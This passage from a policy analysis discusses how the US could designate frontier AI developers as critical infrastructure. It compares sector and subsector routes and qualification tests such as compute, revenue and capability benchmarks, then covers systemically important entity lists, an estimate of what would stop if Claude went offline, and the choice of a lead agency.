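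Even without a new sector, CISA could apparently use its appointment power to seat frontier developers on a cross-sector or information technology council and start work within months. This would give developers a place in the discussions, but CyberScoop's account of the notice mentions only the power to appoint council members, not a power to add a single company to a sector. A council seat does not necessarily bring any of the legal consequences of designation.

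### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who acts | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sector by presidential memorandum | The President | A separate sector with its own lead agency and plan | A later president can cancel it |
| Subsector | The President, normally on the Secretary's advice | A distinct place for AI inside an existing sector | Less prominence, and no more permanence |
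| Act of Congress | Congress, with the President's signature | Lasting status, and any powers or money Congress adds | Slow and uncertain |
| Existing information technology sector | CISA and the companies | Access to existing partnerships without a new designation | No agency or plan devoted to AI |

Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers a presidential memorandum. It is the quickest way to create a full sector, and it can name a lead agency in the same document. Only Congress can give that agency new regulatory powers or a budget.

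Congress could also create the sector, because federal law allows a lead agency to be "designated by law or presidential directive". This route is uncertain, as members introduced bills to create a space sector in both Congresses that sat from 2021 to early 2025, but neither Congress created one. The President can provide a council and a lead agency without legislation, so waiting for Congress is worthwhile mainly if the goal is binding security standards or legal protections for companies that share information.

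Instead of forming a new sector, developers could work within the existing information technology sector. The Congressional Research Service describes that sector as including hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers, which plainly covers companies that train models and sell access to them. Participation is voluntary and companies largely identify themselves as members, so no one would have to define frontier AI first.

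AI might get too little attention in such a broad sector. Food and agriculture companies had a similar experience with threat sharing. After their information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) closed in 2008 for lack of active users, a special interest group inside the information technology ISAC represented them. Critics thought the group was inadequate for the threats the industry faced. In 2023 it relaunched as a separate food and agriculture ISAC, still managed by the information technology ISAC. AI developers could also start as a special interest group there and form their own ISAC later if they outgrew the arrangement.

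A subsector is the least discussed route and probably the best fit for frontier developers. It avoids the argument that defeated the space proposal, because the government would not have to separate AI from every industry that uses it. A subsector can also have a different lead agency from its parent sector. Section 9002 refers to lead agencies for subsectors as well as sectors, and in 2006 the government put the Department of Education in charge of a schools subsector within the government facilities sector. An AI subsector of information technology could likewise have its own lead agency, while CISA continued to lead the rest of the sector. The main argument for a full sector is that it could also cover data centres, chips and power equipment, which would not fit neatly within information technology.

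However the sector is created, the founding document should explicitly list the theft or alteration of model weights among the harms the designation is meant to prevent. Otherwise, officials who followed CISA's test literally would plan for outages first.

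## Deciding which AI companies qualify

Almost any definition of a frontier AI developer would include OpenAI. It is harder to decide about Amazon, about a cloud company that rents chips to developers, or about a chatbot maker with millions of users and an ordinary model. Lawmakers and officials have defined these developers by the computing power used in training, revenue or spending, test results and the number of users. A drafter could also consider government use or a company's place in the supply chain. These criteria cover different companies, and some of the criteria can go out of date within a year or two.

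### Computing power and money

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and classifies AI companies by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

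A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take more than nine months.

Under the law, fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one run into stages. The law covers a company as soon as it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Affiliates include parent companies and firms with the same controlling owner. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, thinks affiliates could also include major investors, but the statutory test is control, which a minority stake does not usually give.

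California added the revenue test to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. But revenue doesn't reliably indicate which model weights need protecting, since a well-funded lab with nothing on sale may hold a model that a foreign state wants. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a lab that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The post identified the loophole in a draft federal bill from June 2026, under which a lab without revenue would have had no obligations. The loophole is smaller in SB 53, because the law's basic duties apply regardless of revenue.

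The draft's sponsors fixed the problem in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill's lowest tier has no revenue floor, and duties start on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. The bill also counts spending on AI development, however the company records it. The top tier, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, would contain roughly five companies. The bill was still in a House committee in September.

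*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes making company characteristics, such as yearly spending on AI research or computing, the main trigger. This suits a designation, which covers companies anyway. A spending test would also cover a lab that has expensive secrets but no customers.

### Classified tests under the June 2026 executive order

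President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on tests of what a model can do. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies and, if it does, can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

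Outsiders cannot tell which AI companies qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define the term, and warns of gaps if officials choose narrow criteria or major developers decline to take part. Officials finished the framework in August, but Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that they had still not published it in mid-October.

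Covered models are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Another source, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), summed up the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean".

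Testing measures the abilities that make a model worth stealing, and it can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But the order's benchmark tests only cyber abilities, so a model that excelled at biology or AI research but not at hacking might not be covered. The benchmark also classifies models, not companies. A drafter could apply it to companies by saying that a developer qualifies for as long as it holds the secret weights of any covered model, including an unreleased one.

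Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to score just below the threshold. It also makes mistakes harder to catch, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres that do not depend on developers' money, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. If that decision imposed legal duties on a company, the company would also need a way to contest it.

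### Users and government customers

A House bill, H.R. 8094, would cover a company if its model has seriously risky capabilities, more than 10 million monthly users, or more than 10 million monthly downloads, or if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*.

If the aim is continuous service, the number of hospitals, utilities and payment companies that would lose an essential function within a day of a model stopping would be a better measure than its number of users. User counts do not measure how much people depend on a model, and a hospital that cannot admit patients without one matters more than a million people who use one for recipes. They also miss indirect use, since a customer who talks to a bank's assistant may not be counted by the company whose model runs it. To measure dependence, CISA would have to ask the hospitals, utilities and payment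 companies, and many may not know which models their software suppliers use.

Government use is easier to measure. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a threshold of $100 million in potential federal contracts would have covered all four. But officials could then change a company's status by ending a contract. In March 2026, days after Hegseth ordered his department to phase out Anthropic's tools, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude model was central to the US campaign in Iran. A contract test could have excluded Anthropic while the military still relied on its model.

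### The supply chain boundary

Americans for Responsible Innovation would draw the sector around four parts of the AI supply chain:

- the models themselves, including their weights and specialised software
- computing infrastructure, such as AI data centres
- the design and manufacture of AI chips
- the platforms that deliver models to customers

An organisation or facility qualifies for the sector if its primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. Infrastructure from other sectors also qualifies if it was built specifically for AI computing or becomes an inherent part of it. The group's examples are the communications links between AI data centres, and the transmission lines and on-site generators that power those data centres.

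Including the whole supply chain in the sector would reflect the fact that models cannot run without chips and electricity, and would let one agency plan for the whole chain. But a generator beside a data centre would then belong to both the energy and AI sectors, so its operator would have to deal with two lead agencies. A council of chipmakers, utilities, cloud companies and model developers would share few threats, and developers would be even more reluctant to speak frankly there. A new lead agency would also have to spread its staff over thousands of sites, even though a handful of companies hold the most valuable secrets.

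The "primary purpose" test also makes the boundary less certain. AI is the primary purpose of some of Amazon's data centres but not of Amazon itself, so the result depends on whether officials apply the test to the company or to individual data centres. The group suggests that CISA and NIST classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them and how much harm they could do. That could narrow the list, but the group gives no numerical cutoffs.

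### Eight companies compared

The table applies one version of each test. The compute and revenue tests use SB 53's thresholds. Revenue is for 2025, the year that applies under the law through 2026. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, so most of the compute column is inferred. Because the government's capability test is secret, the table uses the standard in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. The think tank names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models. The user test is H.R. 8094's threshold of 10 million monthly users, and the government test is $100 million in potential federal contracts.

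The last two companies are hypothetical. One is a cloud provider that rents chips to AI developers and has $5 billion in revenue. The other is a chatbot firm with its own small model, 20 million monthly users and $50 million in revenue.

| Company | Compute | Revenue | Capability | Users | Government use | Supply chain parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, about $13 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models, chip design, delivery |
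| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, several billion dollars | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Models, delivery |
| Google | Yes | Yes, about $400 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
| Meta | Very likely | Yes, about $200 billion | Arguable | Yes | Unclear | All four |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Yes | Yes, over $10 billion | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Models, computing, delivery |
| Amazon | Probably | Yes, over $700 billion | Arguable | Probably | Yes, mainly as a cloud supplier | All four |
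| Cloud provider | No | Yes, but it trains no frontier model | No | No | Depends on its contracts | Computing, delivery |
| Chatbot firm | No | No | No | Yes | No | Models, delivery |

OpenAI and Google pass every test, and Anthropic would too without its dispute with the Pentagon. The first six companies probably meet both of SB 53's thresholds, but a strict capability test might select only three. H.R. 8094 would probably cover SB 53's six plus the chatbot firm, because a company has to meet only one of its triggers. The supply chain boundary includes all eight.

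The simpler tests misclassify some of the invented companies. Losing the chatbot firm would upset its users but hardly debilitate the country, and its small model is not worth a spy agency's effort. The cloud provider fails every model-based test even if it holds customers' model weights, so companies like it need a separate rule.

### Hard cases

Open-weight models have published weights that don't need to be kept secret, and the executive order's framework leaves these models out. Nolan reports one view that the exclusion may help developers trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles, and an opposing view that it may lead customers to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

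Designation should be based on each model rather than on the developer's general release policy. A developer that plans to publish a model still needs to protect it until release day, because an early theft would give the thief a head start. After release, the developer's main duty should be to help users check that their copy is genuine. If a hospital network depends on a published model, it needs reliable service from the companies that host the model rather than from its developer.

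SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue along with a developer's own, so a rich parent company can't avoid heavier duties by placing its frontier lab in a small subsidiary. This is a sensible way to decide which companies can afford those duties, but it makes less sense for deciding what to protect, since an AI sector doesn't need to include Amazon's grocery shops or all of SpaceX's rocket factories. The designation could cover the unit that trains the models and any other part of the group that can access the model weights, and make the parent responsible for compliance. Where the parent already belongs to another sector, as cloud providers belong to information technology, one audit should count for both.

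**Foreign developers.** The June framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that". US officials also would not share threat intelligence with Moonshot or Alibaba, and they cannot protect weights that those companies have already published. An allied developer such as France's Mistral is a more realistic candidate. If American hospitals or banks came to depend on Mistral's American data centres, the United States could cover those data centres without claiming authority over the company's headquarters. Google DeepMind has an American parent, but its headquarters are in London, where British law governs matters such as staff vetting.

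A start-up can quickly become a frontier developer under SB 53 but not count as a large one until later. In August 2026, according to Nolan, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that will use AI to automate research. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an investor and will provide computing for at least a year. Suppose Discovery Loop trained a model past 10²⁶ operations in spring 2027 and earned $600 million by December. It would be a frontier developer from the start of that training run, but it would not be a large one until January 2028, because that status depends on the previous year's revenue. If Alphabet controlled the start-up, Alphabet's revenue would also count, and Discovery Loop would be a large frontier developer from the start of the run.

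A company in that position needs protection before it has had time to build its own. The designation could begin when a developer starts a training run above the threshold. The developer would have immediate access to government help and about six months to meet the heavier duties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes audits and tests as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Phasing in the duties would spread that cost over time but not remove it.

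### Reviewing the line

Developers can game a compute threshold because it is unclear which operations should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate synthetic training data, work lost when a run fails and restarts, or a model's learning after release. A company just above the threshold has a reason to choose the answers that put it below. To detect this, the lead agency could require confidential notice of every run above half the threshold, then check each year whether reported totals cluster just below it.

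A fixed threshold becomes over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper, because it covers more companies, including some that are years behind the leaders. The sponsors of SB 1047, SB 53's vetoed predecessor, tried to prevent this by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. To show over-inclusion, an annual report could give the number of covered companies and how far each one's best model trails the leading model. If a company trailed by more than 18 months in two consecutive reports, the agency could release it from its duties.

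A fixed line can also miss powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better techniques halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in one year will take about an eighth as many two years later. The government could test the strongest models below the line every six months and treat the line as too high if any of them matches a covered model.

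A review of the definition is useful only if someone can act on it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and each year after. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. A federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is stricter still, requiring a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition.

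The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official change the thresholds by rule, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) mentions only a power to increase them. Increasing them would address over-inclusion, but not the under-inclusion of future models like o1-mini. The official should be able to raise or lower the thresholds, after public notice and comment and with published reasons.

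If the designation is mainly meant to protect secret model weights, the most practical rule has two steps. A company would come under review when it starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations or spends more than a set amount on AI development. The government and an independent assessor would then test whether the company's best model is close to the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would qualify now, while Meta, SpaceX and Amazon might qualify, depending on their test results.

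## Listing individual companies as systemically important

A government can protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without creating a sector for them. It can list the few companies, across all sectors, whose failure would spread to many others, and give them more help or stricter duties than other companies. This approach could suit frontier AI because so few companies train frontier models. US officials have had such a list since 2013, but being on it has never had many consequences for a company.

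### The section 9 list

The list began with section 9 of the White House's executive order *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), which directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause "catastrophic regional or national effects". The Secretary had to notify the owners confidentially and explain the decision, and owners could request reconsideration.

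Employees of these "section 9 entities" got priority for the security clearances they needed to read classified threat reports. In 2017 the White House ordered agencies to work out how else they could support the companies. The companies had almost no obligations in return. The 2013 order gave agencies no new power to regulate, and lead agencies only had to report each year on whether listed companies were taking part in a voluntary security programme.

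The order also barred the Secretary from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, which would probably have kept ChatGPT off the list. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* describes a later debate in Congress over whether Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services had become too important to exclude.

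### The Solarium bargain and the failed bills

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to devise a cyber defence strategy, proposed a stronger version in which Congress would create a category of "systemically important critical infrastructure". It would cover companies whose disruption could have "cascading, destabilizing effects", according to Federal Times' *a new label to better protect critical infrastructure* (2020). The government would help defend these companies against foreign states. CIO Dive reported that they would get intelligence, resources and, if they complied with their duties, a liability shield. In exchange they would meet security baselines and report incidents to CISA.

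Congress never enacted this bargain, mainly because its supporters could not agree on the duties. Three senators included the idea in the U.S. Senate's *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* (2021). That October, Representatives John Katko and Abigail Spanberger introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* (2021). Their bill offered priority for CISA's services, joint planning and clearances, but contained no security duties. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Katko, Spanberger Lead Major Effort To Secure Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure* (2021), the sponsors said it would bring benefits "without any additional burden". ProPublica's *H.R.5491* lists the bill's last major action as the day after its introduction.

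Jim Langevin, a House Democrat who had served on the commission, thought Katko's bill fell short of what the commission intended. His own version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54* (2022), would have capped the list at 200 companies and required more of both the government and the companies on it. Intelligence agencies would normally have had to warn a listed company of a credible threat within five days, and of an imminent one within 24 hours. CISA could have required listed companies to identify their critical suppliers, software and other dependencies, and to describe how they managed the risks. A company could have challenged its listing in federal court.

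The House passed a defence bill with a version of this proposal in July 2022, but the proposal did not become law. GARP (2022), a risk managers' association, described a controversy that included fears about the consequences of companies' information being disclosed or stolen after they handed it over. It also noted that Yvette Clarke, who chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, had objected to Katko's bill because nobody had studied its benefits and burdens enough. Including duties alarmed the companies the bill would cover, but leaving them out had lost the support of the commission's backers. A frontier AI version would face the same problem, although with only a handful of companies to negotiate with.

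### The list under NSM-22

President Biden revived the list without Congress. In NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum that also set out the current sectors, he told CISA to identify "systemically important entities". These are organisations that control critical infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. The new list replaced the section 9 list and is not public. It guides which companies get federal help first, and regulators are supposed to consider it "where appropriate". CISA created an office for the work, according to Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office*.

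Banks already have regulators who can demand more of them once they are listed, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent. Listing a developer under NSM-22 would therefore give it priority for help and little else. *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) criticised the memorandum for leaving out the benefits and burdens of being listed, and made filling that gap the first of its ten recommendations to the next administration and Congress.

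By the following year, the commission's former members and staff had more basic worries. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that the government had fully implemented about 35% of the commission's 82 recommendations, down from 48% a year earlier. The report's five urgent fixes, as summarised in HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025), were mostly to restore money, staff and councils that the government had cut, and did not include the list of systemically important companies.

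### How officials would build the list

Analysts usually start with a function rather than a company. CISA's 55 national critical functions include generating electricity, providing medical care and operating payment systems. For each function, analysts identify what it needs to keep working, who supplies those things, and who supplies the suppliers. A company that appears under many functions is a candidate for listing, even if few people have heard of it.

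They then estimate the harm if the company stopped operating, which depends on how long it is down, how many people lose the function, whether staff can do the work another way, and how quickly customers can change supplier. The final ranking should use the harm that remains after customers have tried to adapt. Otherwise a popular but easily replaced service would outrank a little-known one that nobody else can provide.

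Mapping the dependencies is the hard part, because many organisations do not know whose model their software runs on. AI can help, and the Energy Department already uses it to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). But AI cannot account for contracts that nobody has disclosed. The supplier reports proposed in Langevin's amendment would have provided much of the missing information.

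### What would stop if Claude went offline

Anthropic is a useful test case because there is some public evidence of how one large customer depends on its Claude models. There is no public account of how its other customers depend on them, so most of the table below is an estimate. The scenario is that every Claude model becomes unavailable at once, without warning.

| Function | After a day | After a week | Time to switch |
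|---|---|---|---|
| Military planning and intelligence | Analysts work more slowly, possibly during an operation | Units move to other tools or add staff | Weeks to months on classified networks |
| Writing and repairing software | Projects slip and some security fixes are late | Unfixed flaws build up | Hours to days for most programmers |
| Bank fraud checks | Little changes where older systems do the checking | Investigators fall behind on complex cases | Days to months, depending on testing |
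| Hospital notes and administration | Staff return to typing | Backlogs delay some appointments | Days to weeks |
| Power and water operations | Little changes if Claude only advises operators | Planning and maintenance slow down | Months if Claude controls equipment |

On these estimates, a day without Claude would be expensive and annoying but would not meet NSM-22's test, except perhaps during a war. A week would come closer, mainly because of the effects on the military and the buildup of unrepaired software. The last row could reverse this conclusion, because if a utility let Claude operate equipment and had no manual fallback, people could lose power or water within minutes.

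General figures on AI use do not measure how much depends on one developer. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* reports that around half of National Health Service trusts in England have AI tools that help review chest X-rays, and that 86% of UK financial firms use AI. Many of these tools are specialised systems that would keep running if Anthropic's Claude stopped.

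A programmer can often switch to a rival model by choosing another name from a menu, but an organisation that has built Claude into its own software must rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and sometimes get new approvals. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's tools. That is a rough upper estimate of how long switching takes, since it was a planned withdrawal and not an emergency.

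If a developer failed, its customers would also all be switching at once. Suppose three developers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of the market's use, and the two smaller ones can each serve a fifth more than they normally do. If the largest fails, its rivals can absorb only 12 of the missing 40 percentage points, leaving 70% of the displaced work unserved. The rivals could make room by limiting free accounts or moving chips from training to customer service, though moving chips would probably take days. A listing could therefore help by settling in advance which hospitals, utilities and military users get priority. A fallback also needs to run in a different data centre from the model it replaces, or the same fire could disable both.

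This estimate will change with the market. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, sees significant uncertainty about how much of the market cheaper, "good enough" models will take. Switching gets easier if these models take over. CNAS warns that a provider that pulls far ahead could become too big to fail, and that the government could then lose some of its power to protect national security.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Anthropic's best model, Claude would keep running, so every cell in the table would read "nothing changes" and the theft would score zero. But the thief could later harm banks and utilities that have never bought anything from Anthropic by using the model to find flaws in their software.

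A dependency map also leaves out unreleased models, because they have no customers. NSM-22's "disruption or malfunction" does not cover theft. The Katko-Spanberger bill came slightly closer because it directed CISA to consider "unauthorized access", but only where the access would interrupt a critical function. A list that covers frontier developers needs a second score that measures what an attacker could do with a stolen model. Anthropic would probably qualify on that score today, whatever its dependency score.

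### Growing dependence on AI

The estimates in the table may not last. *Load-Bearing*, the December 2026 Carnegie paper by Pendleton and colleagues on AI in critical infrastructure, found that adoption is outpacing the ability to manage its risks. The paper compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing them to cyber threats they still struggle with. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They also point out that an AI error at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

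The paper recommends building in resilience now, using established practices for adopting risky technology, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. It addresses this recommendation to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, which means much of the work would fall on AI's users as well as its developers. *From Code to Concrete*, by Kolasky, who co-wrote the paper, is more specific. It calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, so that a failure in one component does not spread.

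A stress test would be a good way to check the estimates for Claude. A hospital or utility could switch the model off for an afternoon, with staff standing by, and record what stopped. If nothing important stopped, officials would have a reason to leave the developer off an availability list. The organisation could repeat the test each year as it gave the model more to do.

### From companies to assets

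CISA now doubts the value of listing whole companies. In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, mocked how it used to talk to companies, "Congratulations, you're with this company, and you're a Section 9 entity". He wants to tell a company which function makes it critical, identify the assets that support that function, and agree on a measurable level of resilience for them. At a large bank, for example, the process that supports bulk payments matters far more than a nearby branch. By November, CISA had chosen roughly 100 companies for talks as an early product of this approach.

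At a frontier developer, the important assets would include the servers that hold the weights, the encryption keys, the system that installs new model versions, and the computers that serve essential customers. The consumer app would matter much less. Listing these assets is better than labeling the whole company because engineers and inspectors would know what they need to protect and check.

However, Andersen does not seem to have reached this conclusion about AI. He told GovCIO Media & Research that AI is derived from critical infrastructure, and that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", such as data centres and communications. That view accounts for outages but not for the theft of model weights. CISA's method can cover the weights if officials accept that a set of files can be a crown jewel.

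Americans for Responsible Innovation objects more broadly to listing individual companies. It argues that vulnerabilities extend across companies, so no single company can defend against them and the government must protect AI as a whole. This is a good argument for sharing warnings widely, but a weaker one for treating all companies alike, because CISA has too few people to examine the defences of every company that sells an AI product.

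### Secrecy, targeting and weak duties

If the list is secret, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it. Customers cannot ask why their supplier is missing, and the public cannot tell whether a company persuaded officials to add or remove it. Smaller developers may also suspect that the government is helping their largest rivals. Langevin's amendment addressed that complaint with a clause stating that sharing intelligence with listed companies did not count as favouring one private company over another. The clause might settle a lawsuit, but smaller developers left off the list would still not receive the intelligence.

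Officials should publish the listing criteria and the names of listed AI developers, but keep the map of those companies' dependencies secret and avoid storing all of it in one place. Defenders of secrecy usually argue that a public list would help attackers choose targets, but foreign intelligence services already know about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the names reveal almost nothing. The map is far more sensitive because it would show which utility has no fallback, which supplier serves several developers and where the model weights are. An intruder who stole it could skip months of reconnaissance.

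The lack of duties is the more serious weakness. After 13 years of lists, a company can still be officially listed as vital to the country without having to meet any additional security requirements as a result. An agency can put a frontier developer on the NSM-22 list quickly and should probably do so, since giving it priority for clearances and threat warnings takes few resources. Requiring that developer to protect its model weights would take a contract, a regulator with existing authority, or a new law.

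## Choosing the lead agency

If AI becomes a sector or subsector, one agency has to lead the government's work with it. The law gives a lead agency a long list of tasks and almost no power over companies, so a good choice would be an agency that has the skills and staff for the work and that developers will talk to. CISA is the obvious candidate because it already leads the information technology sector. But it has lost about a third of its workforce, and four other departments have some claim to the job.

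### Duties without powers

Congress set out the lead agency's duties in the same 2021 defence act that created the five-year review of sectors. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sorts these duties into six groups. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Duty | What the lead agency does | Example for frontier AI |
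|---|---|---|
| Sector coordination | Acts as companies' daily federal contact and chairs the government council | Gives every developer the same team to call |
| Incident management | Supports response and recovery, and helps CISA | Assists a lab that finds an intruder near its model weights |
| Risk management | Helps owners find weaknesses and recommends security measures | Recommends hardware limits on outgoing data |
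| Information sharing | Passes on threat information and identifies what intelligence owners need | Requests intelligence on spies applying for lab jobs |
| Risk assessment | Ranks threats, vulnerabilities and consequences | Compares theft, sabotage and outages |
| Emergency preparedness | Writes joint plans and runs exercises | Rehearses the theft of an unreleased model |

A lead agency can recommend security measures but cannot order companies to adopt them or to answer questionnaires. According to GAO, taking part in this work is voluntary even where the lead agency also regulates the industry.

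Any power a lead agency has over companies comes from another law, and the agency might choose not to use it. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the Transportation Security Administration, which for years had the power to regulate pipeline security but preferred voluntary standards. It issued binding directives only after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

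A sector's lead agency and its regulator can be separate. The Department of Homeland Security leads the nuclear sector, while the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules and oversees protection against deliberate attack. This arrangement could suit AI because no agency currently has both the technical skill to understand developers and the legal power to direct them.

The 2021 act requires lead agencies to carry out most of their duties in coordination with CISA's director. Developers would therefore deal with CISA whichever agency led, so choosing another agency would add that agency's expertise to CISA's.

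### How lead agencies have performed

For its 2023 review, GAO sent the same written questions to the nine departments and agencies responsible for the 16 sectors, and interviewed CISA officials. The answers were the agencies' own accounts, which probably flatter them, but they still described serious problems:

- Officials for 11 sectors said voluntary participation made their work harder, for example because they could not collect information.
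- Officials for 13 sectors planned to ask for more staff or money. Some said that without dedicated funding, sector work was a side duty.
- Officials for 10 sectors were putting off some of their new duties until CISA issued guidance, and CISA had no timetable for finishing it.

GAO has made more than 80 recommendations that, if fully carried out, could help agencies meet their duties. In 2026, it reported that CISA had not yet told lead agencies how to work with other agencies on risks to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

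Few agencies know whether their work is effective. Officials for nine sectors collected some feedback, but only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads the water sector, tracked its results. Tracking them did not make water systems secure. The EPA had to withdraw a cybersecurity rule in 2023, and in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described an attack that forced a water system to stop pumping at one station and operate by hand.

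GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that the lead agencies for only three of the 16 sectors had worked out how widely their companies used the government's standard cybersecurity framework. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is more directly relevant, found that every lead agency had submitted a required assessment of AI risks in its sector, but none had fully completed the required steps. The Department of Homeland Security was partly at fault. GAO found that its guidance did not have agencies fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do. These were first attempts, but they suggest that experience in running a sector does not bring expertise in AI.

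In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service assessed these partnerships using existing studies. It reached mixed conclusions and warned that rigorous research on the subject is scarce. One 2011 study found that companies' security spending depended mainly on their own costs and benefits, and that many owners expected the government to cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack. A lead agency for AI would face a similar problem. A developer loses money if someone steals its model, but it does not pay for most of the damage the thief then does to others.

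The Congressional Research Service also found that oil and gas companies did more voluntary security work offshore, where they are heavily regulated, than onshore, where regulation is lighter. Regulation may make companies more willing to cooperate, perhaps because they would rather help write a standard than have one imposed on them. This evidence comes from only one industry, and companies may also do more offshore because accidents there can be especially costly. Still, developers may share little information with an AI lead agency that has no regulator behind it.

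### Energy compared with food and agriculture

The Energy Department is one of the stronger lead agencies. It told GAO that its existing work covered the duties in the 2021 act. Its office for cybersecurity, energy security and emergency response runs exercises with companies, states and other agencies. The Energy Secretary can order grid operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency, a power few other lead agencies have over their sectors.

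Even so, it is hard to show that this has made the grid safer. In 2018 GAO recommended that Energy and five other departments develop ways to judge whether their sectors' cybersecurity efforts were working, and by December 2022 none had fully done so. GAO later reviewed ransomware in four sectors, including energy, and made 11 recommendations to four agencies, some about finding out which security practices companies had adopted.

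Food and agriculture is a weaker case. The Agriculture Department leads the sector jointly with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), published in November, checked their cybersecurity work against 16 requirements in the 2021 act. The two agencies had met most of the requirements but had met five only partly or not at all. All five concerned information sharing or emergency preparedness, the help that an AI developer facing foreign spies would need most. Both agencies attributed the shortfalls to a lack of staff and resources.

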